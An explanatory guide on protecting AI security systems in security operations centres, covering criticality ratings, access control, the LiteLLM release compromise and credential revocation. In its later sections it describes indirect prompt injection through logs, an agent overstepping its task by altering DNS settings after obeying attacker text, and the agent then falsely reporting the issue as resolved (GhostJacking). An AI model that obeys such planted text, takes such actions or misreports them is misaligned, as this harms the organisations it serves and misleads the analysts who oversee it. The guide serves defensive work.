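# Securing AI Security Tools as Critical Systems

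## What an AI security system is and when it counts as critical

An AI security system is a deployed AI model that detects, assesses or responds to security threats, together with the software, accounts and data around it. Companies and public bodies use these systems to sort security alerts, look for malicious code, investigate break-ins and, in some cases, cut an intruder off from the network without waiting for a person. Most work in or for a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them.

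Security operations centres (SOCs) adopt AI security systems mainly because of the volume of alerts they have to handle. A SOC gathers its logs in a security information and event management system (SIEM), which raises an alert when a log entry matches a rule or looks unusual. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but somebody has to check each one. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists uses of AI in defence that include sifting alerts, picking out the most serious and suggesting actions during an attack. The draft also reports that some teams are experimenting with groups of AI agents that find attacks and act against them while checking one another.

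Attackers also have reason to target an AI security system. It has access that intruders want, it processes text that intruders have written, and its verdicts determine which events human defenders review. A defence can therefore stop working without any dashboard showing a problem. Kim, a fellow of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argues in *Securing AI to Benefit From AI* that defenders should protect AI as rigorously as any other critical system, because every organisation that tries AI in its security operations enlarges its attack surface, knowingly or not.

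### The main kinds

Many newer systems contain a large language model (LLM), which reads and produces text. In a SOC, the LLM judges logs, files and alerts. An agent is an LLM connected to tools, which are functions in the surrounding software that let it query or change systems. To use a tool, the LLM writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to look up who owns a computer. The software runs the request and returns the result as text.

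An alert triage assistant helps decide which incoming alerts to close as harmless and which to pass on for investigation. Simpler versions only summarise alerts or sort them by urgency and leave analysts to close them, while stronger versions close alerts themselves.

An investigation and response agent usually starts where triage ends. It queries the SIEM and other systems to work out what happened, and may then disable a user's account, block an internet address, or isolate a computer, which means cutting it off from the network except for a link that administrators use to manage it.

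Malware and code scanners that use AI check whether a file, a software package or a proposed code change is malicious. Organisations often place them in the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated process that tests, builds and publishes software. Code that passes the scan can then reach everyone who uses the product.

Machine-learned endpoint detection is older and typically involves no LLM. It runs on each endpoint of a network, such as a laptop or server. A classifier trained on many examples of harmful and harmless programs scores files by their features or running programs by their behaviour, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. An attacker cannot give instructions to a classifier like this, but can keep altering a file until its score drops. Anyone with a copy of the model can do this in private. For this reason, Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in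 *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3*, warn against sharing trained models, especially those an organisation relies on for security decisions. They also point out that a similar public model may serve the attacker just as well.

Indirect prompt injection is a weakness specific to LLM-based systems, in which a model may follow instructions hidden in the material it analyses. The model receives the operator's instructions and this material as one body of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which part has authority. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* explains that SOCs are especially exposed because intruders' activity generates part of the logs that defenders study. An intruder who controls a field in a web request therefore controls a few words of what the model will read. The project tested this on a log summariser, and the hidden instruction took effect in 16.1%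 of 2,250 runs across five small open models.

### One alert, from log line to action

The examples from here on use the same invented company and numbers. The company's triage agent reads 10,000 alerts a month, closes 9,000 and passes 1,000 to human analysts. Of the 10,000 alerts, 50 are real attacks. The agent can also isolate any of the company's 2,000 computers.

One night, a word processor on an accounts department computer starts a command-line program, which contacts an internet address that no machine in the company has contacted before.

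1. A sensor on the computer writes a log line with the time, the user, the names of both programs, the full command and the address. If this is an attack, the attacker chose the command and perhaps the file name too.
2. The SIEM stores the line. One of its rules covers office programs that start command-line programs, so it raises an alert.
3. The agent's software collects context, such as the owner of the computer, earlier alerts of the same type and what other organisations have reported about the address. It joins all of this to the company's standing instructions and sends the whole text to the LLM.
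4. The LLM returns a verdict, harmless or suspicious, with a few sentences of reasons.
5. Conventional software reads the verdict. It closes the alert or places it in the analysts' queue.
6. If the verdict is severe enough, the agent also requests isolation. The company's endpoint management tool carries out the request because it comes from a service account (an account used by software instead of a person) that has permission to make it.

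In this sequence, the LLM affects the company only through conventional software and an account with a definite set of permissions. An organisation can restrict both without understanding how the model works internally.

When there are too many logs to send to the LLM, some systems add a retrieval step that searches them and passes on only the excerpts most relevant to the analyst's question. The summariser that the Emerging Evaluations Project tested works this way. An intruder's log line can therefore fail to reach the LLM, or can be passed on because it resembles the kind of event the analyst asked about.

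If the night-time alert is a real attack and the agent judges it harmless, it becomes one of the 9,000 alerts that month that no analyst will open. The usual figures, accuracy and the number of alerts closed, will not reveal the mistake. An agent that passes on all 50 of the month's attacks and closes 9,000 harmless alerts has judged 9,050 of 10,000 alerts correctly, an accuracy of 90.5%. An agent that closes all 50 attacks and passes on 1,000 harmless alerts instead has judged 8,950 correctly, or 89.5%. These are the best and worst possible results at this workload, yet their accuracy differs by only one percentage point, and both agents close exactly 9,000 alerts. The miss rate, which is the share of real attacks that the system judges harmless, is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second, but the company can only learn it by finding out which alerts were attacks.

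### What "critical" means

For security purposes, a system is critical if its failure would stop a defence the organisation relies on, or work the organisation cannot do without. This is an operational judgement about a particular system in a particular place, and the people who run that place have to make it.

Critical infrastructure, unlike a critical system, is a category in policy and law that covers whole sectors of the economy. Cisco's *Critical Software Security and the Cyber Executive Order* notes that the United States has 16 such sectors. A company's sector doesn't determine whether its systems are critical. A bakery chain is not on any list of vital digital services, but its triage agent may be the only thing that looks at most of its alerts. An electricity company is in a critical sector, but the chatbot that helps its staff write newsletters can fail for a week without harming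 the grid.

Three official texts come closer to the subject, and a reader who must deal with auditors should know how each uses its words.

**US "EO-critical software".** Executive Order 14028, of 2021, directed NIST to define critical software for federal purposes. NIST's *critical software* glossary entry, which still carried the definition in March 2026, covers any software that has, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of five attributes. The component

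- runs by design with elevated privilege, or manages privileges;
- has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources;
- controls access to data or to operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment;
- performs a function critical to trust; or
- operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

An agent that can isolate computers clearly meets this definition, and so does endpoint detection software, because it needs deep access to the machine it protects. In July 2021, NIST followed the definition with security measures for using such software. These cover access to the software, the data it uses, maintenance, detection and recovery, and training for the people who work with it. They remain sensible for an AI security system, but they predate LLM agents and don't specifically address programs that might follow instructions contained in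 a log file.

The **EU Cyber Resilience Act**, a 2024 regulation, puts duties on the makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act sorts products by type, and its list of "important" products includes SIEM systems and software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware. Intrusion detection and prevention systems are in a stricter class of that list, and their makers generally need an outside assessment. The Act uses "critical" only for a short, separate list of hardware, such as smartcards, so a SIEM is not critical under the Act. The "important" list does not name triage agents, and whether one belongs there will depend on its core function, which is the Act's test.

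The EU AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure such as water, gas or electricity supply. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this category. An AI system that only guards a water company's office network is therefore not high-risk on this ground. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties itself. This one concerns only legal classification, and the water company may still depend on the system.

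The American definition is based on privileges and trust, the Cyber Resilience Act on the type of product, and the AI Act on harm to people and property. None of them depends on what happens in a given SOC when a verdict is wrong, so an organisation can comply with all three and still not know which of its AI systems it most needs to protect.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile (NIST IR 8596), which is still a draft, is the document that addresses AI in defence most directly. It applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas and colleagues divide the subject into three areas: "Secure", on protecting AI systems; "Defend", on using AI to defend; and "Thwart", on resisting attackers who use AI. An AI security system falls under both Secure and Defend. Secure covers the model and the data, machine-learning infrastructure and suppliers behind it. Defend covers opportunities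 from anomaly detection to automated lockdown, though Megas and colleagues caution that organisations will need to keep evaluating whether these capabilities are mature enough for their needs. They connect the two areas by arguing that AI-enabled defences work better when the AI systems involved are well secured.

The draft also assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, which the profile supplements. It leaves AI undefined, so its advice applies to endpoint classifiers as well as LLM agents.

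The profile's progress has been slow. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and received more than 1,400. It held further working sessions in April and May, including one on agentic AI, and had planned to release a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft of December 2025. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under a 2026 executive order.) Anyone who cites the profile in a policy or contract should specify the December 2025 draft, because NIST has already proposed changes to parts of it.

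### Rating a system with three questions

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its examiners a framework in November 2026 that offers a model for this kind of judgement. Classification may depend on the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the system has been given and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). For example, a simple rules-based agent that may initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists further factors that examiners may weigh, including whether an action is reversible and how broad the system's permissions are. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework*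 (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, ranging from Tier 4, for tools under human control with no customer or financial data exposed, to Tier 1, for systems with significant autonomy and a possible customer or financial impact.

The regulator wrote the framework for the ordinary business of banks, and it creates no new requirements or scoring formula. Its tiers do not transfer directly to a SOC, where the worst outcome is often an event that nobody notices, but three questions are enough to apply its principle there.

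**What does the system read?** This question helps identify who can cause a failure on purpose. Logs, emails, files and web requests all contain words that outsiders chose. If the invented company's agent missed 2% of attacks at random, it would miss one a month on average, and no intruder could count on getting through. But an intruder who has found wording that the agent obeys can evade it reliably. Where outsiders can write any part of the input, a low average error rate is therefore no reason to discount a severe consequence.

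**What can it change?** The answer should come from the permissions of the system's service account, not from product descriptions. Kim advises teams to verify continuously what their agents can do, rather than what someone intended them to do, because agents' capabilities often change faster than their design. Closing an alert counts as a change, even though it alters no computer, because it removes an event from human view.

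**What stops working if it is wrong or absent?** People tend to notice quickly when the system is absent. If the company's agent went down, its analysts would face 10,000 alerts a month instead of 1,000, and they would notice the same day. A wrong verdict gives no such warning. An absence can also go unnoticed if the surrounding software closes alerts whenever the model fails to answer. Engineers call this failing open, which means that a broken check lets things through. Failing closed means that a broken check holds things back.

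The answers lead to one of three ratings. A system is *critical* if a wrong or missing output can by itself disable a defence or halt essential work before a person would notice and step in. It is *elevated* if a wrong output can mislead people who still have the evidence and look at it. Otherwise it is *ordinary*. The table rates three systems that the invented company might run.

| | Log summariser | Triage assistant that closes alerts | Autonomous responder |
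|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Logs, partly in attackers' words | Alerts and context, partly in attackers' words | Alerts, logs and query results, partly in attackers' words |
| What it can change | Nothing | The status of 10,000 alerts a month | The network connection of 2,000 computers |
| If it is wrong | An analyst starts from a misleading summary | An attack disappears among 9,000 closed alerts | An intruder stays connected, or staff lose their computers |
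| If it is absent | Reading takes longer | Analysts face ten times the alerts | People must isolate computers by hand |
| Rating | Elevated | Critical | Critical |

The summariser's rating is the least certain of the three because it holds only while analysts go back to the logs. The Emerging Evaluations Project doubts that they always will, because a SOC rewards speed and human review can become a formality when people must approve machine-written summaries under pressure. The rating also depends on what the summariser is connected to. In the project's test, the manipulated summary contained a contact address planted by the attacker, and in the scenario the summary fed a ticketing system that could escalate it. A summariser with that kind of connection affects other systems, so it deserves the higher rating even if it is still called a summariser.

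The triage assistant's rating depends on whether it has permission to close items. A version that can only sort the queue would be rated elevated, provided the analysts review the whole queue each day. If they never reach the end, ranking an item low has the same effect as closing it, so the assistant is critical.

The responder can do damage by isolating computers it shouldn't, as well as by failing to isolate those it should. If it isolates one laptop by mistake, an administrator can reverse that in minutes. But the same permission covers all 2,000 computers, including the ones administrators would use to reverse the mistake, so the rating depends on the account's total reach. The rating would be the same if the responder were a plain script with no AI. The company has also automated more than Kim recommends. Kim would automate log parsing, merging duplicate alerts and gathering context,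 but would leave response decisions to people, arguing that these decisions rely on context that AI cannot fully grasp.

### Is AI just ordinary software?

One objection is that an AI security system consists of software, servers, accounts and data, which security teams already know how to protect. Much of this is correct. Anti-malware programs ran with high privileges and read hostile files long before anyone connected an LLM to a SIEM. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which summarizes comments on the Cyber AI Profile, reports that stakeholders strongly and consistently wanted NIST to build on existing practice rather than invent something separate for AI. It also notes that encrypting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the same job as encrypting any other stored data. The OCC similarly tells bank examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category.

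The objection does not hold for the step in which the model reads and assesses input. When a hostile file crashes a conventional scanner, engineers can find the faulty code, correct it and confirm that the file no longer does any harm. When an LLM follows an instruction in a log, there is no faulty line to correct, because the model is designed to follow written instructions. Megas and colleagues describe AI behaviour and vulnerabilities as more opaque and harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and some vulnerabilities, they write, are inherent in the model or its training data. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy devoted to attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

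Responding to an incident is harder too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that response methods built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, partly because a technically secure system can still cause harm through a wrong output. In the invented company, an agent that closes the alert for a real attack may have suffered no intrusion, crash or data loss, so nothing triggers the usual incident response. The report shows that participants see a gap in existing methods, but it does not measure how often those methods fail.

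The dispute shows in the profile's wording. The draft used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever AI added no new considerations. Some commenters objected that this hid differences such as prompt attacks and the theft of model weights, and suggested minimum standards for things like agents' privileges and recovery tests. NIST now prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which lets readers see where AI does add something. For a SOC, the sensible reading is that ordinary controls come first and cover most of the system, but that additional controls are needed where the system reads, judges and acts on hostile material.

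### Does the label spread effort too thin?

The opposite objection is that if every security tool is critical, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. The American definition drew this complaint as soon as it appeared. Sonatype's *What Does NIST's Definition of Critical Software Mean*, a software vendor's blog post, went through the attributes one by one and asked, "is any software not critical?" The question is fair, because almost any program connects to a network or depends on something that does.

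NIST has met the same difficulty in the Cyber AI Profile. The draft labelled its recommendations high, moderate or foundational priority, but commenters found the scheme unclear, and NIST now prefers to drop it. One reason is that priorities differ between a hospital, a shop and a power company, and that today's AI priorities may soon be normal practice. Another is that an organisation may struggle to get money for a measure with the lowest label, even if that measure is the most important one for that organisation.

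This counts against a single ranking for everybody, but a local rating is still necessary because somebody has to choose where the effort goes. The three questions avoid dilution only if some systems rate low on them, and some do. Suppose the invented company also has an LLM that drafts the SOC's monthly report from figures that analysts have already checked, and another that answers staff questions about the password policy. Neither can change a system or hide an alert, and if either were unavailable for a week, people would write the report and answer the questions themselves. Both are ordinary systems that need only the access control and updates that any office software needs.

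The rating also depends on what a system is allowed to do, so the company can shorten its list of critical systems by removing permissions. If the log summariser has acquired an unused connection to the ticketing system, removing that connection returns its rating to elevated and costs far less than defending a critical system. But the triage agent would remain critical even if the company removed its power to isolate computers, because it would still close 9,000 alerts a month that nobody else reads.

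## Controlling who can reach and change the AI system

The invented company's triage agent closes 9,000 alerts a month, and its settings determine which ones. Anyone who can edit those settings can hide an attack without touching the SIEM or the LLM. For example, someone could add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions stating that word processors in the accounts department start command-line programs as part of a reporting tool. The agent would then close the night-time alert. Access control has to deal with both an intruder who might add that sentence using a stolen password and a colleague who might add it believing it to be true.

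### Six things to protect

Administrators use the administration console to create accounts and keys, connect the agent to other systems and turn logging on or off. Someone with full rights to it can usually give themselves access to everything else. Analysts need to read the agent's verdicts every day, but they don't need this console to do it.

The system prompt contains the agent's standing instructions, and the detection settings include score thresholds and lists of events to ignore. Although the prompt is plain text, it has the effect of code, so it belongs in a repository that records who changed which line and when, not in a shared document that anyone can edit.

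Model and routing configuration determines which LLM evaluates the alerts, which provider runs it, and where requests go if that provider doesn't respond. A new destination added to this configuration would receive copies of the company's logs and return verdicts on them.

The knowledge base holds reference material that the agent consults, such as a list of approved software, the owner of each computer and notes on past alerts. A false entry that assigns an intruder's internet address to a known supplier could change the agent's verdict without any change to the prompt. Many people have good reason to edit the knowledge base, so a blanket ban on edits would not last long.

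A provider key is a string that an AI provider accepts as proof of which customer sent a request. Once the key is in a secrets manager, a store that supplies credentials to software on request, nobody needs to see it again.

Finally, anyone with permission to publish a new version of the agent can replace its code and settings in one step. The table shows a workable way to divide access to a critical system at the invented company. The hardware security keys it mentions are small devices that prove their owner is present at login, using a secret that never leaves the device.

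| | Who can change it | How they authenticate | What needs a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration console | Two or three named administrators | Single sign-on with a hardware security key, from the internal network only | New administrators, new administrator keys, turning off logs |
| System prompt and detection settings | Detection engineers | Single sign-on with a security key | Any change that could close more alerts |
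| Model and routing configuration | Platform engineers | Single sign-on with a security key | Any new model, provider or address |
| Knowledge base | Analysts for notes, a named owner for each list of trusted items | Single sign-on for people, a separate service account for each automatic feed | New trusted items and new feeds |
| Provider keys | Administrators, who can replace a key but not read it | A security key for people, a short-lived credential for the software that fetches the key | New keys and higher spending limits |
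| Publishing a new version | The build pipeline, once two people have approved | A separate hardware device for each approver | Every release |

Detection engineers may object that getting a second approval takes too long during an attack. The rule for detection settings answers most of that objection because it requires a second approval only for changes that make the agent close more alerts. An engineer working alone can make the agent pass on more alerts, and if the change is a mistake, analysts will see it in their queue within hours. They would get no such signal if the agent closed too many. When a change that closes more alerts can't wait, one person could make it on condition that it expires after a few hours unless a colleague confirms it. Revoking a key should never require a second person.

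The platforms that host the AI system, such as the code repository and the cloud service, also have owner accounts. An owner can often switch off the approval rules. Two people should hold these accounts and use them only for work that requires an owner. Neither should use an owner account to create credentials for software.

### Why an AI gateway concentrates risk

Many organisations send their AI traffic through an AI gateway, a server that passes requests to AI providers and usually stores the providers' keys. Each application gets its own key to the gateway and never handles a provider's key. An administrator can cut off an application by revoking its key, and can set spending limits and keep logs in one place. Without a gateway, the provider keys are stored in the configuration of every application, and someone has to keep track of them all.

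But the gateway's administrator key gives access to everything behind the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that an attacker who takes over a server running LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, can obtain every provider key, the database password, the credentials of any connected tools and agents, and the text of all prompts and responses. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the same server. Obsidian Security therefore advises organisations to treat the administrator role as control of the server and to limit who holds it.

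An attacker in this position can also alter traffic. In the invented company, the gateway would sit between the agent's software and the LLM. Whoever controlled it could change the verdict on a single alert from "suspicious" to "harmless", or forge a severe verdict so that the agent isolated a computer. Engineers who tested the LLM or the prompt would find nothing wrong, because the LLM would have judged the alert correctly and the prompt would be intact.

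*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten of the roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login. Careful operators also had to keep up with flaws in the software. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported such flaws on 15 October, with advice to patch immediately.

Gateway logs need the same protection as API keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that a fault in its handling of custom guardrails, the filters around a model, could write API keys in plain text into logs and monitoring data. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could have read the keys.

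The safest arrangement for a critical AI security system is a separate gateway with its own administrators and provider keys, and with no administration page on the internet. This adds a server to maintain, but it prevents administrators of the company's password-policy chatbot from altering triage verdicts.

### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, an attacker used LiteLLM's own release process to publish a malicious version of the gateway. The attack began with a key that LiteLLM had known about for months. The fullest account is the company's root-cause analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), which corrects the company's first statements. A day before the analysis, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that LiteLLM suspected the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability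 and found credentials in logs.

The key was in a configuration file that went into a public code repository on 27 May. It was the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code. Staff noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the file's entry in the repository and listed the exposed keys for revocation. They never revoked the master key, and it went on working for 136 days. Overwriting the entry could not recall any copies that outsiders had already made. *A revocation task that stayed open until somebody had tried the old key and seen it fail would have broken this link.*

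On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took a token, a string that software presents in place of a password, for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The platform needed a token only so that its agents could submit code changes for review. This one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker owner-level access to every repository. Two-factor authentication made no difference. GitHub issues this type of token after the second factor, Wang explains, and does not ask for the factor again, even for sensitive actions. *A service account whose token could do nothing except propose changes to a few repositories would have broken this link.*

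The attacker next went after more identities. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) puts this step at 22:11 to 22:12 UTC the same day. Code that the attacker had placed in temporary branches, which are side copies of a repository, made the build pipeline send its stored secrets to an outside address. They included tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Wang adds that the attacker searched other internal systems too, mainly for the keys of AI providers. *A pipeline that withholds its secrets from code nobody has reviewed would have broken this link, and so would keeping engineers' personal tokens out of the pipeline altogether.*

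Eleven days later the attacker turned to the release process, first submitting a discreet change that would make it fetch its code from somewhere else. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and pushed the change directly. The process then fetched its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", one hyphen away from the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". *Rules that no single owner can switch off would have prevented this.* An alarm triggered by switching off the rules might have too. The Hacker News places the tampering between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC and the first malicious package at 11:39, which would have left at least half an hour to react, though it was around four in the morning in California.

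The last obstacle was the release approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had begun letting any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. *Keeping the device rule would have blocked the release, at least until the attacker used the owner's token to remove the rule.* Wang acknowledges that the token would have allowed this, and believes the attacker used separate identities to avoid standing out in the audit logs.

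LiteLLM version 1.107.0, containing credential-stealing malware, appeared on PyPI, the public store for Python packages, and minutes later as ready-to-run images on Docker registries. The attacker then deleted the records of the release run. An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registries. Wiz, a cloud security firm, cites data showing about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

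LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process shortly before the October attack. After a compromise in March, its *Security Update* announced isolated environments and stronger security gates. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* also lists a private release repository, signed images and the approval account tied to an office laptop. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat multiple independent controls.

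Wang's analysis gives two reasons why those defences failed. The company had itself relaxed the device rule, and the owner's token could override the remaining restrictions. The second reason matters more because it means that all the controls depended on the owner's account staying secure. The signatures could not help either, because LiteLLM had introduced build records so that users could verify that a release came from the company, and this one did come from the company's pipeline.

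### Long-lived and short-lived credentials

A long-lived credential works until somebody revokes it, while a short-lived one expires after minutes or hours, and the software using it must then prove its identity again to get another. Long-lived credentials are easier to set up and keep working if the service that issues credentials goes down. But they depend on people remembering to revoke them, and that failed at LiteLLM. Even with a 90-day limit, the leaked master key would have expired on 25 August, more than six weeks before the attacker used it.

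Attackers value credentials that stay valid for a long time. In August 2025, attackers put malware into Nx, a tool that developers use to build software, and stole tokens from its users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* describes a second wave in which attackers used stolen credentials to make organisations' private code public. They concentrated on GitHub command-line tokens, the same type that LiteLLM lost, because these give prolonged access.

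Expiry does little against an intruder who controls the place where software obtains its credentials, because the intruder can request new ones. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM had already moved to "trusted publishing" before the October attack, which meant PyPI accepted its releases based on the pipeline's identity instead of a stored password. This left no password to steal, but the attacker controlled the pipeline and didn't need one. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has also signed its releases without a stored key, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could still sign a malicious release.

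A credential's scope therefore deserves attention before its lifetime. Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. An attacker can do lasting damage in an hour with an owner's token, but the attacker here could only have caused a nuisance with a token limited to proposing code changes, even if it never expired. At the invented company, the triage agent's gateway key should work only for the model that judges alerts, only from the agent's server and only up to a spending limit. If an AI provider offers only long-lived keys, the company can give each AI system its own key and replace it on a fixed schedule.

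### Two accounts or two devices

Requiring approval from two accounts protects well against honest mistakes and against a single dishonest employee. But the system checks only for a second user's credentials, so this protection fails when one intruder holds two people's tokens.

Approval by two devices requires each person to confirm on hardware that holds a secret and never releases it. A remote attacker would have to steal both devices or trick both holders into confirming, which is much harder than copying two secret strings. It is also less convenient for the team. LiteLLM's original rule depended on one device in one office, and the company dropped the rule as soon as it wanted faster releases. A team that expects to publish often would do better to register devices for four or five approvers and accept any two of them. This gives an attacker more people to try to trick, but that seems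 acceptable if it means the team will keep the rule.

The invented company should require two devices for releases, new administrators and new provider keys. Two accounts are a reasonable compromise for detection settings, because they change too often to require two devices and its engineers can quickly reverse a bad change. The approval step should still reject stored tokens and require a fresh login with a security key. With that requirement, LiteLLM's relaxed rule might have stopped the attacker, provided the attacker had not used the owner's token to remove it.

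Neither method makes the second person look at what they are approving. The malicious source differed from the genuine one by a hyphen, which a tired engineer could miss. The approval screen should show where the code comes from and highlight any changes since the last release. For a prompt edit, it could list last month's alerts that the agent escalated but would now close.

By contrast, anyone on call should be able to withdraw a bad release alone. LiteLLM's Docker images stayed available for 57 minutes longer than its PyPI package while colleagues tried to reach the right people.

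### A revocation drill

Few organisations seem to practise revoking credentials. Only 20% have a formal process for revoking API keys, according to NHIMG, an industry site that sells training on machine identities. NHIMG has a commercial interest in that figure, but LiteLLM's experience shows how an informal process can fail even after staff have spotted the leak. The invented company could run the following drill every three months, with a different credential each time.

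1. Choose a credential without warning, such as the triage agent's gateway key, declare it leaked and start a clock.
2. List every place that uses it. Check the list against the gateway's logs, which may show uses that nobody remembered.
3. Issue a replacement and confirm that the agent is still judging alerts.
4. Revoke the old credential at the service that accepts it. Deleting it from a file or a repository doesn't count.
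5. Try the old credential from another computer, on every service that used to accept it. Some tokens carry their own proof of validity and, as NHIMG warns, may work until they expire unless the receiving service checks a list of revoked ones.
6. Work out which other credentials a thief could have reached with the old one, and revoke those in the same way.
7. Stop the clock when the last attempt fails, and attach the refusals to the record.

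LiteLLM's response in May did not reach step 4. Step 6 matters whenever a thief may already have used the credential. Revoking only the master key would have achieved nothing by the evening of 10 October, because the attacker had already taken the owner's token.

Timing how long it takes to replace a gateway key lets the company compare its speed with attackers'. The Vanguard USA reports that the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the October release. A company that needs two days to replace a gateway key should assume that a thief will use a stolen key before then.

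### Signs that access control is failing

Some warning signs appear in ordinary records. If the list of tokens shows an AI system working under an employee's name, the system probably has far more access than it needs, and it will stop working when that employee leaves. An owner account that is active every week has become somebody's everyday login. Approvals that arrive seconds after each request suggest that the second person isn't reading the requests, or that no second person is involved.

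Unfamiliar accounts deserve the same suspicion. On the first day of its investigation, LiteLLM found an unrecognised user with an innocuous name on an internal gateway that was open to the internet, according to Help Net Security. The final analysis found that the tokens were stolen another way, but an administrator who reviewed the user list monthly could have questioned that account sooner.

Temporary exceptions are the easiest sign to check and perhaps the most telling. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule only days before the attacker exploited the change. Every exception should have a named owner and an end date, and the software should automatically restore the original rule on that date. An auditor can ask for the list of current exceptions. If the team has to compile it from memory, some of the exceptions are probably no longer needed.

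## Limiting what the AI system is allowed to do

Security keys, second approvals and short-lived credentials keep intruders out of the triage agent's settings, but an intruder may be able to direct the agent without logging in, by getting text into a log it reads. Suppose the command on the accounts department computer includes text telling the agent to isolate the administrators' machines, and the LLM follows it. The agent's software then sends the request from the usual server with a valid credential, and the endpoint management tool carries it out. The invented company should therefore treat its agent as an account that an outsider may take control of, and decide in advance how much that account can do.

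### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is led into using its own valid permissions on someone else's behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the same directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, then let it overwrite the billing records.

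Nobody had stolen a password, and the permission check had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Extra rules about file names didn't solve the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some customers had good reason to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that each identify one file and carry permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

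An LLM that reads logs receives the company's standing instructions and an outsider's words in the same text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that engineers may never be able to make an LLM reliably keep the two apart, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting those tools, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job.

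Correct authentication doesn't help, because it only establishes which account sent a request. Authorisation then establishes whether that account may make it. Both checks pass when the triage agent asks to isolate a computer on an intruder's behalf, and the records look normal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with a purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's broad access to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

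### GhostJacking

In August 2026, Tenet, an Israeli start-up, demonstrated confused deputies of this kind at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas and named the technique GhostJacking. In the main case, described in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a Cloudflare web firewall blocked a hostile request and copied it into a log word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent followed the attacker's instructions in the request and changed the organisation's DNS settings, which direct visitors and email to the right servers. The change sent traffic to the attacker's domain, and the agent reported the issue as resolved.

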